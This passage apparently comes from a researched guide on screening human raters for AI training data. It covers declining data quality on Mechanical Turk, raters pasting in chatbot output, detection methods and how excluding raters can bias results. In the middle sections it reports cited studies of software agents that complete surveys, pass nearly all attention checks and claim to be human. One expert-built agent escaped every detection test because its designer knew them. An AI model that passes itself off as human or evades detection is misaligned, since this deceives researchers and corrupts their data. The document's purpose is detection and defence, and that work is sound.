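The clearest evidence of decline comes from Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025), in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*. They surveyed about 400 American residents per platform in January 2021 and about 400 per platform in February 2024, with no minimum approval rate. Each survey included three checks, two bogus items and one hidden instruction. In 2021, Mechanical Turk workers passed about as many checks as people on Prolific. In 2024, they passed an average of 2.28, compared with 2.79 on Prolific.

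Their other answers deteriorated far more. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related questions. It is near 1 when the answers agree closely and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Platform and questionnaire | Alpha, 2021 | Alpha, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical Turk, self-esteem | 0.935 | 0.631 |
| Mechanical Turk, enjoyment of thinking | 0.925 | 0.072 |
| Prolific, self-esteem | 0.932 | 0.935 |
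| Prolific, enjoyment of thinking | 0.870 | 0.891 |

Prolific's figures hardly moved, so the questionnaires are unlikely to have caused the change. A developer who had chosen Mechanical Turk in 2021 for its consistent answers would have had the least consistent pool of the four platforms by 2024.

The 2024 survey also included a less familiar test, an infrequency scale of 11 statements that nearly all attentive people answer in the same direction. Only 22 of the 429 Mechanical Turk workers (5.1%) passed it. More than three-quarters of the full group failed the scale despite passing at least two of the three ordinary checks. The 22 who passed the scale had alphas of 0.94 and 0.84 on the two questionnaires, so the platform did have attentive workers, but very few.

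Esch and colleagues suggest that workers could spot the usual checks but mistook the infrequency scale for another questionnaire. That would explain why the checks missed the problem but not why the other answers became so inconsistent, which suggests that the pool of workers or their habits had also changed. Some of the answers may have come from software, as the next section discusses.

Later in 2024, Shimoni and Axelrod also found inconsistent answers, except among master workers. But Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study that found substantial inattention even among masters, so the label may not guarantee the same quality in every sample.

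In August 2026, Amazon announced that it would permanently close Mechanical Turk on September 30, according to CloudResearch's *Connect*, a page that promotes a competing service. A developer switching platforms should ideally have the old and new pools judge the same items for one round. Once the old pool is gone, new raters can still judge old items if the developer has kept the items and the original answers.

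### Comparing platforms and devices

Esch and colleagues' 2024 survey covered two more platforms. Qualtrics, best known for survey software, also recruits participants, and Pollfish reaches people mainly through mobile apps.

| Platform | Checks passed, out of 3 | Passed the infrequency scale | Cost per response | Used a mobile device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical Turk | 2.28 | 5% | $1.86 | 5% |
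| Qualtrics | 2.36 | 91% | $4.36 | 73% |
| Pollfish | 2.52 | 86% | $4.40 | 76% |
| Prolific | 2.79 | 97% | $2.07 | 33% |

How much the platforms differed depended heavily on the kind of check. Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics did not differ significantly on the three ordinary checks, but they differed widely on the infrequency scale. The hidden instruction separated the platforms better than the bogus items, which most people on every platform passed. A developer comparing two vendors should therefore use several kinds of check, including at least one that regular participants are unlikely to know.

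Mechanical Turk was the cheapest platform per response, but dividing the cost by the share who passed the infrequency scale gives about $36 per attentive person, compared with $2.13 on Prolific, $4.80 on Qualtrics and $5.12 on Pollfish. An approval filter or the use of master workers might have improved Mechanical Turk's result.

Platforms differ partly in screening that the customer never sees. In 2021, Esch and colleagues recruited from Pollfish through its own interface, which used AI to remove suspect responses before delivering the data, and through a third-party channel, which did not. Of all the groups in that survey, people from the filtered route passed the most checks and people from the unfiltered route passed the fewest. Requiring participants to pass two of the three checks would have excluded hardly anyone from the filtered route but a fifth or more from the unfiltered one.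 The routes also used different survey software, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. But if a vendor adjusts a hidden filter between rounds, its customers could see their raters change without knowing why.

The device people used mattered much less than the platform. After accounting for platform, age, distractions and other factors, Esch and colleagues found no significant direct effect of device on attentiveness. Phone users did somewhat worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. On Prolific, they solved an average of 2.08 out of 3, compared with 2.26 for computer users. People chose their own devices, so the phones themselves may not have caused the difference.

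This is reassuring for short questionnaires but less so for rating, because comparing two long replies on a small screen means scrolling back and forth, which these surveys didn't require. Requiring a computer would avoid the problem but change the pool of raters. Esch and colleagues cite estimates that about 47% of households worldwide have a computer, while about 74% of people have a smartphone.

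### Moving a screen to another country or language

Mechanical Turk had more than 500,000 workers from 190 countries in 2014, according to Paolacci and Chandler (2014). A study open to all of them draws on a very different population from one restricted to the United States, and an attention check written in English may measure their English proficiency. Goodman, Cryder and Cheema (2013) found that 71% of native English speakers passed a hidden-instruction check, compared with 29% of other participants.

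At those rates, a pool that is 80% native speakers would have a pass rate of about 63%. If their share fell to 40%, the pass rate would fall to about 46%. A developer might think the raters had become careless, when the only change was that fewer of them found the text easy to read.

A pass rate can't settle the cause, because it combines how many people are careful with how often careful people pass:

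pass rate = share careful × their chance of passing + share careless × their chance of passing

An 80% pass rate on a translated screen could mean that everyone is careful but the translation confuses them one time in five. It could also mean that 21% of people click at random and pass a quarter of the time, while the rest pass 95% of the time. A better translation would help in the first case, but the second requires reducing the share of people who click at random.

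The same removal rule can exclude many more careful people when the checks become harder to understand. For example, a rule might remove anyone who fails two or more of ten checks. If a poor translation lowers a careful person's chance of passing each check from 95% to 80%, their chance of removal rises from 9% to 62%.

Before using a translated check to remove anyone, a developer can try it on people known to read carefully in that language, such as professional translators who didn't work on it. If they pass 95% of the time, a low pass rate among raters is a reason to look more closely at the raters. But translators read unusually well, so the trial should also include careful people with about the same education as the raters. If the translators pass and these people fail, the check is testing literacy, which the developer should measure separately, and only if the job needs it.

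## Raters who use AI, and automated participants

A rater can now pass many of the usual screens without doing the work. Some people do most of a task themselves and paste in a chatbot's answers for the tedious parts. Others have a model do the whole task and submit its output. On some accounts, software answers every question and a person only collects the pay.

The kind of damage depends on how the AI is used. A rater who pastes in an AI-written comment may still have made an honest choice between two replies, but one who hands the whole task to a model contributes no judgement. An operator who automates accounts can do the same on a larger scale, so that one model produces the ratings of what appear to be 50 people.

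When raters copy an AI model's judgements, agreement can rise without the labels improving. Suppose raters are each right 70% of the time on two-way comparisons and make independent mistakes, so any two agree 58% of the time. Then half of them start copying the same model, which is also right 70% of the time. Agreement rises to about 69%, while average accuracy stays at 70%. A majority vote of three raters becomes less accurate, falling from 78% to 74%, because at least two of the three often copy the model's mistakes. If the model were more accurate than the raters, copying would improve the labels, but the developer would be paying people for answers it could have got directly from the model.

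### How common AI help is

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI. In June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize abstracts from a medical journal. They had trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46. The classifier labelled the other five as human, which is encouraging, but five summaries are too few to estimate its false-positive rate reliably.

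A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used AI. Summarizing a medical abstract takes a person more time and effort than choosing the better of two replies, and a chatbot can do it easily, so these figures probably overstate AI use among raters.

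Later estimates vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, anyone who pasted text into all or nearly all of the open-ended answers, and anyone who admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%), although both groups had approval rates above 98%. With only 50 people, the true figure for Prolific could be from about 2% to 19%. Amazon has since announced Mechanical Turk's closure, but developers may still be using data that workers produced there after 2022.

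*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and the rate did not rise detectably over that period. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The drop in the overall rate when they are excluded suggests that even they used ChatGPT on only about one submission in 20.

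The 1% could be too high or too low. Weekly ChatGPT users are probably more likely than others to use it for work, but about three-quarters of them also used other AI services, which the histories don't cover. People who relied heavily on AI might also have been reluctant to share their records. Still, the study covers many kinds of ordinary work rather than one task where AI use is likely.

People don't only use chatbots to write, and for rating projects the kind of help matters as much as the amount. In about 53% of the assisted submissions, people used AI for a choice, a rating or an exact answer. In 55%, they used it for something subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation, and many submissions involved both.

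Asking people whether they have used AI on studies gives a much lower figure. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026, and 11% of those asked directly said they had ever done so. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, which kept their individual answers private. Comparing lists with and without the statement about AI gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If they resembled the 408 workers, more than 40% of all respondents should have used it on a study at least once. Either the 408 were unusual, or many people forget or don't count an occasional question to a chatbot.

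### What happens to the answers

AI help can improve individual answers but make the dataset worse, because the answers become more alike. In Veselovsky and colleagues' study on Prolific, the summaries their classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for the others, but scored 46 on a measure of similarity, compared with 27. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes instead of one, but expressed them in more similar ways. A developer who wants to know what users care about could easily mistake the longer answers for more thoughtful ones.

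People who use AI to write their survey comments may answer the other questions carelessly. Only 67% of the people Xu and Malkin flagged got a reading question right, compared with 91% of the others, even though the leading chatbots could answer it. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a chatbot write their comments and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. However, 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, so the gap may mostly be a difference between platforms. Either way, a well-written reason is no longer good evidence that the rater chose carefully, which weakens checks like Meta's audits of written reasons.

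### Software that answers surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether a program using OpenAI's o4-mini model could complete a survey and pass as a person. For each run, Westwood gave the program a random background, including an age, a level of education and a political party, and it kept its answers consistent with that background and with each other. It took 20 attention checks from published research 300 times each and made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. When asked whether it was human, it always claimed to be.

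This is strong evidence that passing an attention check no longer shows that a person read the question, but it does not show how many such programs take part in studies. Westwood tested his program on surveys he had assembled himself, without first getting it through a platform's enrolment checks, and he acknowledges that researchers lack a precise measure of the scale of AI fraud.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can finish a survey once somebody gives it the link. They say that running agents on a platform for months is much harder because platforms track people's identities, devices and behaviour across many studies. They also complain that he withheld his code, so others can't check his results. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Two of the five, Rothschild and Gordon, have worked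 for or advised Prolific.

Gordon also led a study that tried to count the agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), a checker Prolific developed flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were poor, but real chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality, so Gordon suspects that most of the flagged responses came from older, simpler bots. In an open letter citing the same research, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now.

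In a trial, the checker caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. But only five agents produced those 125 surveys, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the checker would detect others. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test the checker.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), a third team led by someone called Zhang, did not have that problem and got higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught many agents and hardly any people, then counted anyone who failed at least one.

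| Source | People | Failed at least one test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

These are failure rates, so they include some honest people. A standard correction is

share automated = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

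If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the Mechanical Turk sample were automated. These estimates may be too high, because a person at home who looks up an answer or pastes one in can also fail the tests. Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from the in-person group's.

The tests might also have missed some agents. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey, but never caught the one whose designer knew every test, so developers should keep their tests private and change them often. The undetected agent took almost three times as long as a person and cost about six times what the survey paid.

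The cost of running AI agents may not keep them off platforms for long. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that some freely available agents could complete a survey competently and cost very little to run. A low count of automated participants this year is therefore a poor guide to next year's count.

### How well detection works

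Typing and pasting records are the best single check in these studies. Zhang and colleagues' typing test flagged none of the 211 people who took the survey in person. It caught every commercial agent working alone, and between 63% and 100% of runs in which a person helped the agent. The false-alarm rate at home may be higher, since people behave differently under supervision. For example, students in Xu and Malkin's in-person pilot didn't browse other websites during the survey, which online participants often do.

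Simpler rules based on the same records do badly. In Xu and Malkin's main groups, 31% of people copied or pasted something at least once, many of them innocently. Flagging people who often switched browser tabs matched the researchers' judgement 80% of the time, but flagging nobody would have matched it 77% of the time. Flagging people who finished too fast wouldn't have worked either, because the suspected AI users tended to take longer.

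These records also show very little when a rater only clicks on the better reply. Sehgal and colleagues point out that Prolific's detector of AI assistance covers only open-ended questions. A developer can ask for a typed reason on some items, but this is a better test of whether the rater used AI to write the reason than of whether they used it to make the choice.

The accuracy of detectors that analyze the text itself depends heavily on the task. The classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues trained on medical summaries was at least 97% accurate on test examples. GPTZero, a general detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries, and OpenAI's detector at the time identified 26% of AI-written texts. General detectors may have improved since 2023, but they still only estimate the probability that a text is AI-written. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software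 Engineering Surveys* (2025) used a general detector to support manual review and cautions that it can't replace human judgement.

Developers can measure a detector's false alarms on answers that people wrote before ChatGPT came out, because anything it flags there is almost certainly a mistake. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) ran detectors on seven survey studies and found significantly more apparent AI text in the studies from after 2022 than in the earlier ones.

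Asking people whether they used AI is easy but misses most AI use. In the second Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. Experienced readers are also unreliable. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers who judged the answers accepted 11 people whom pasting records or self-reports had flagged, and suspected six whom neither had flagged.

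Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models can screen out AI agents well for a while. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test of a video check that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with only 17% of AI agents. But agents have different weaknesses. Rilla and colleagues ran nine agents 40 times each on a survey that 3,242 people had also taken, and no single check reliably caught them all. One widely used service for spotting automated traffic caught none, while another caught some agents every time and others never. The agents' written answers differed from people's more than their timing or ratings did, which is another reason to collect some writing even when the developer mainly wants ratings.

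Identity checks limit how many accounts one operator can run, but they can't stop a verified person from using a chatbot. People can also sell their accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker numbers. In the same article, the researcher Litman reports that many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English, so a strange answer is weak evidence that software wrote it.

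Supervised work is the most secure option and usually the most expensive, but a developer could supervise only a small group in person. Having this group judge the same items as the online raters would show how often each test flags honest people and whether the online ratings differ from the supervised ones.

### Preventing AI use

Asking people not to use AI reduces its use somewhat. In the second experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 people into nine groups. They used a classifier to estimate AI use, which was 28% with no restrictions, 24% with a direct request not to use it, and 16% when they also disabled copying and pasting. However, people who received the request included fewer of the important keywords in their summaries, even among those whose work looked human.

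Preventing participants from pasting text can also change how they cheat. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation, and at least 27% still seemed to have used AI. Blocking pasting also removes one of the best signs of AI use, so a developer may learn more by allowing it and recording when it happens.

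### The cost of false alarms

When few accounts are automated, even a good test flags more honest people than automated accounts. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' five tests to 1,000 participants, assuming that the tests catch every automated account and wrongly flag 2.4% of people.

| Automated accounts | Automated accounts flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
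| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 24 | 70% |
| 5% | 50 | 23 | 31% |
| 40% | 400 | 14 | 3% |

A failed test that justifies removing someone from a bad pool is closer to a reason for a second look in a good one. If false alarms are independent, removing people at their first failure would lose about 22% of honest raters over ten rounds of these tests.

Checks that nobody has tested on verified people are riskier still. For *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, researchers asked 509 CloudResearch participants to type a highlighted word exactly as shown, including its odd capitalization, to screen out AI and inattentive participants. They excluded 69 people (14%) for wrong or blank answers. Some of the 69 may have typed the word with normal capitalization.

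An honest person who fails a check may lose more than one payment, because a rejection lowers the approval rate that decides which other jobs they can take. Someone with 100 approved tasks would drop below 98% after three wrongful rejections. Xu and Malkin avoided this by paying everyone, including those they suspected. If 1% of the accounts in a pool are automated, paying those accounts adds about 1% to the bill, which seems worth it to avoid punishing honest people.

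Paying everyone removes the deterrent to using AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. They recommend combining signs of AI use across many studies before judging a worker. This makes sense because a few people account for most of the AI use.

### When AI help is allowed

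Raters can sometimes use AI legitimately. Prolific's rules prohibit it, as Mechanical Turk's did, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. A developer with its own raters can set other rules. Using AI to look up a fact or translate a reply may well improve a rating. In red-teaming, a fault is worth knowing about even if the person who found it used automated tools.

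Whether raters should use AI depends on what their answers are supposed to measure. Aung (2026), in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses*, points out that surveys assume people's answers reflect their own knowledge, beliefs and experience. A project that collects personal preferences makes the same assumption, so raters shouldn't let a model choose for them. A model could still help a rater in Brazil explain their choice in English.

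If raters may consult a model about the judgement itself, the screen should measure what the person adds. Suppose that a model is right on a share a of the items. If the rater corrects a share c of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a share h of its correct answers, then

accuracy of rater and model together = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × c

If a model is right 85% of the time, a rater who accepts all its answers scores 85% and adds nothing. A rater who corrects 40% of its mistakes and overturns 5% of its correct answers scores about 87%. A set of 20 ordinary gold questions would hardly distinguish the two raters, because the model would get only about three of them wrong.

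A better test would contain equal numbers of items that the model gets right and wrong. The person who accepts everything would then score 50%, and the other about 68%. The items the model gets right are necessary because without them a rater could do well by rejecting every suggestion. Developers should also give everyone the same model and record what it suggested, since otherwise they can't tell a better rater from one with a better chatbot.

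## Whom screens exclude, and how exclusion biases results

A screen that removes the right number of people can still bias the data if they differ from those who stay. It may remove careful people more often from some groups than from others. In an experiment, it may remove different kinds of people under each condition. If it compares people's answers, it may remove some for their opinions.

### Unequal false exclusion

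False exclusion, the removal of a person whose work was good, can be much more common in one group even when each check is only slightly harder for its members. If careful second-language speakers pass each of ten checks 90% of the time and careful native speakers pass each one 95% of the time, a rule that removes anyone who fails two or more checks will exclude 26% of the second-language speakers and 9% of the native speakers.

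Real gaps in pass rates can be far wider. At the rates Goodman and colleagues found for a hidden-instruction check, a pool split evenly between native and non-native speakers would become 71% native speakers after screening. If 60% of native speakers and 40% of non-native speakers prefer a new model, screening would raise its preference rate from 50% to 54%.

A developer can restore the balance by giving more weight to the second-language speakers who remain, but this reduces precision. Of 1,000 people, 500 would pass, and the weighted sample would be about as precise as an unweighted sample of 410. The larger problem is that second-language speakers who pass probably have better English than those who fail, and perhaps more education, so weighting doesn't recover the missing opinions. Recruiting replacements until each group reaches a quota has the same weakness.

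Berinsky, Margolis and Sances warned that dropping people who fail screeners limits how widely a study's results apply, because those people differ politically from people who pass. This is true even if everyone who failed was careless, because careless people also have opinions and use chatbots.

The groups a check will remove are hard to predict. In the surveys by Koralesky and colleagues, the youngest people copied their comments about as often as the oldest in the first round, but much more often in the fourth. Developers therefore need to look at failures by group each time they introduce a check.

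Failure rates don't measure how many of the excluded people would have done good work. A developer could find out by admitting a random sample of people who failed and having someone assess their work without knowing who had failed. If 60 of 100 second-language speakers who failed turn out to be good raters, compared with 20 of 100 native speakers who failed, the check is partly testing language skill.

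### Exclusion after an experiment has begun

Developers often run experiments on raters, such as randomly assigning them to see replies from one of two models or to work from one of two versions of the guidelines. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from what they were shown. Excluding people afterwards can undo this similarity if what they were shown affected who was excluded.

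*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) explains the resulting error, which it calls post-treatment bias. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) proves that this bias can occur even when the same share of people fails the check in each group. A manipulation check tests whether participants noticed or understood what the experimenters varied. The proof uses three types of people and can be adapted into an example about raters.

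Suppose a developer shows short replies to 300 raters and long replies to another 300, asks whether the replies are acceptable, and then gives everyone an attention check. Suppose also that the length of the replies affects raters' attention but not their opinions.

| Raters in each group | Opinion of the replies | Check after short replies | Check after long replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 who lose interest in long texts | Acceptable | Pass | Fail |
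| 100 who rush through short tasks | Unacceptable | Fail | Pass |
| 100 who are always careful | Unacceptable | Pass | Pass |

Among all raters, 33% accept the short replies and 33% accept the long ones, which correctly shows no effect. Among those who pass the check, 50% accept the short replies and nobody accepts the long ones. A third of raters failed the check in each group, so comparing failure rates would not have revealed the bias.

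Less extreme numbers also produce a false effect. Suppose 10% of raters lose interest in long texts, another 10% rush through short ones, and half of the careful 80% find the replies acceptable. The true acceptance rate is 50% in both groups. After the exclusions, it appears to be 56% for short replies and 44% for long ones.

Something similar happened when Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on American attitudes to nuclear weapons. Participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory had a 90% chance of success, while a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance. They then had to say whether the article had described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective. The original researchers had dropped everyone who answered wrongly, but Aronow and colleagues collected answers from all 2,733 of their participants,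 who were Mechanical Turk workers.

Similar shares failed when the conventional strike had a 90% chance of success (6.4%) and when it had a 45% chance (7.5%). But after weighting to match the original sample, women made up 24.9% of those who failed at 90% and 63.7% of those who failed at 45%. Those who failed also differed in party, religion, region and race.

Dropping people also changed the result. The original study had found clear majority support for a nuclear strike only when the conventional strike had a 45% chance of success. With everyone included, support was practically the same at 70% and 45%. According to Aronow and colleagues, the people dropped had judged a moderate fall in effectiveness to be a large one. They may have read the article carefully and disagreed with the researchers about what counts as "moderate".

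In an experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, selecting people after the treatment reversed the estimated effect. They showed 1,234 Mechanical Turk workers a short biography of a Colorado judge, which for some workers also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Mentioning Trump lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. After reading the biography, the workers were also asked how close they were to the judge politically. Among those who placed themselves close to her, mentioning Trump appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.

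The mention of Trump had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it. The comparison was therefore between two different kinds of people. Selecting participants by an attention check can cause the same problem if the treatment affects their answers to the check.

Montgomery and colleagues found that the practice was common. Of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 35 selected participants by, or adjusted results for, something that the treatment could have affected. About a quarter of the 75 dropped participants or analysed only some of them on that basis, though not always because of an attention check.

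Anthropic's 5% refusal rule for counting red-teamers' queries carries the same risk, even with random assignment, because the safeguards being compared affect who meets the rule.

### How to avoid the bias

The simplest solution, which both papers recommend, is to give the attention check and exclude people who fail it before random assignment. The treatment can't affect a check that people have already taken, so the groups remain comparable, although the result applies only to people who can pass.

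Questions asked before the treatment may change how people react to it, a risk that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. The risk is probably more serious for a question about political identity than for an attention check. But a check can still make people more careful, so an experiment that opens with one may overstate how often ordinary users would notice an error in a reply.

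If the check has to come later, the developer can keep all raters in the main analysis. The analysis then estimates the effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not raters paid attention. Careless raters will usually make the effect look smaller. If 10% of raters in both groups click at random, a true difference of 20 percentage points becomes 18. That error is preferable to post-treatment bias, which can be of any size and in either direction.

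Aronow and colleagues also show how to calculate the range of effects that the data allow among people who would pass under every condition. In the milder example, 90 of every 100 raters passed in each group, but up to 10 of those 90 might have failed in the other group. The developer can't tell which 10, so it calculates each group's acceptance rate twice, once without the 10 raters whose removal raises the rate most and once without the 10 whose removal lowers it most. The rate could be anywhere from 50% to 62.5% for short replies and from 37.5% to 50% for long ones, so the advantage of short replies could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percentage points. The naive estimate was about 11 points, and the true advantage was 0. In the nuclear weapons study, the ranges overlapped for all the conditions, so they didn't establish which condition had the most support.

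Registering the exclusion rule in advance stops researchers from trying several rules and choosing the one with the best result. It doesn't remove post-treatment bias, because the rule can still exclude different kinds of people from each group. Reporting results with and without exclusions is more informative. *To be or not to be in the sample*, a paper on experiments in accounting, reports that some researchers recommend removing people who fail a screen to gain statistical power, while others warn that this endangers randomization. If the results with and without exclusions differ, those that include everyone deserve more weight, because they keep the groups as random assignment made them.

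The problem is smaller when each rater compares replies from both models side by side, because excluding a rater removes their judgements of both. Excluding individual comparisons can still bias the results. If raters need only a few seconds to judge a new model's clearest wins, dropping the fastest judgements will make that model look worse.

### When a different opinion counts as a mistake

A qualification test scored against researchers' answers selects people who think like the researchers. Suppose two groups of raters are equally careful, but one disagrees with the researchers on about a fifth of the questions and so matches the answer key 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the other group. On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 15, 42% of the dissenting group would pass and 93% of the other group would. If dissenters were 20% of the applicants, they would be 10% of the people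 hired.

InstructGPT's criteria, which rewarded agreement with OpenAI's researchers, could have had this effect, though the hiring team also tried to cover many social groups.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, deliberately collected disagreement among raters. The dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Most projects collect three to five ratings per conversation. For one part of this dataset, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with roughly 70 ratings for each. For the other, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations.

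Careful people could easily disagree about these conversations. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict people's answers, reproduces one in which a person has told the chatbot they are fine. The chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether this reply was unsafe for any reason. Some might read it as a polite way out, others as a cold response to someone who may be in trouble. Aroyo and colleagues also had in-house experts grade how harmful the 350 conversations were, and the experts rated about a fifth of them "debatable".

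Agreement differed between racial groups, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups. White raters were significantly more likely than others to choose their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters were significantly less likely. The rankings may differ because the second measure doesn't correct for chance, so a group that calls nearly everything safe will score high on it. The multiracial group also had only 13 people. Both measures cover agreement within each group, so they don't show which group judged most strictly.

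With only a few ratings per conversation, a minority's view can disappear. If a fifth of the pool thinks a reply is unsafe and the rest think it is safe, most of a random group of three raters will call it safe about 90% of the time. About half the time, none of the three will come from the minority.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for signs of poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Neither sign depends on whether a rater's opinions are popular. The identical-label rule was also fairly unlikely to exclude honest raters, because each rater labeled 350 conversations. Someone who honestly considers only 2% of conversations unsafe would give all 350 the same label less than 0.1% of the time. With 20 conversations, this would happen two-thirds of the time, and the rule would exclude many honest people. The published data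 include the 19 excluded raters, so others can check how much excluding them changes the results.

### Telling careless raters from consistent minorities

A method that assumes one true answer per item, such as Dawid and Skene's, treats any consistent departure from that answer as error. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a Bayesian model that allows groups of raters to have different true answers while estimating each rater's competence.

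Comparing raters with their own group can distinguish a careful minority rater from a careless majority rater, even when both match the majority's view equally often. Suppose a minority disagrees with the majority on 20% of items, and careful raters give their own group's answer 90% of the time. A careful minority rater would then match the majority's view on 74% of items, as would a majority rater who clicks at random 40% of the time and is careful otherwise.

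| Agreement with | Careful minority rater | Partly careless majority rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The majority's view, all items | 74% | 74% |
| The majority's view, where the groups agree | 90% | 74% |
| The majority's view, where the groups differ | 10% | 74% |
| Their own group's view | 90% | 74% |

*NUTMEG* reports that, in tests on synthetic and real data, the model recovered the separate answers of different groups, reduced the effect of spam, and improved the performance of AI models that learn from disagreement. The synthetic tests are more direct evidence that the model finds the right answers, because the researchers know each group's true answers in that data.

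Any method of this kind depends on how the analyst divides people into groups, and opinions often differ within the obvious groups. For the research behind Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies, most of which expressed contrasting values, such as tradition or social change. In every country, substantial numbers of people favoured each combination of values, so a model that grouped raters only by country would still treat many sincere preferences as noise.

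The set of replies offered can also make sincere raters look careless. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model in the usual way, most sets included no reply that expressed traditional values. A rater who wanted such a reply would have little basis for choosing among the four and might answer almost at random. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values made such gaps less common. Before removing inconsistent raters, a developer should check that the sets included replies those raters might want.

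Screens can also err by admitting fraudulent raters. If one operator runs 30 accounts that claim to belong to the same small group, and all of them use the same software, their answers will be highly consistent. A model that treats consistency within a group as a sign of reliability could misclassify these accounts as a minority with distinctive views, so identity checks are still necessary.

### Matching raters to the people affected

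Some developers give more authority to people from the group that a reply might harm. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with 225 red-teamers and 286 raters, many of whom did both jobs. They collected 8,360 conversations in January 2024 and paid participants by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush.

Each red-teamer's instructions included a safety rule to break, a level of aggression, and a kind of use to imitate. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the rest.

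Two people then rated whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", and explained why. For attacks on a social group, the raters normally belonged to that group. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and added a third rating. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three ratings.

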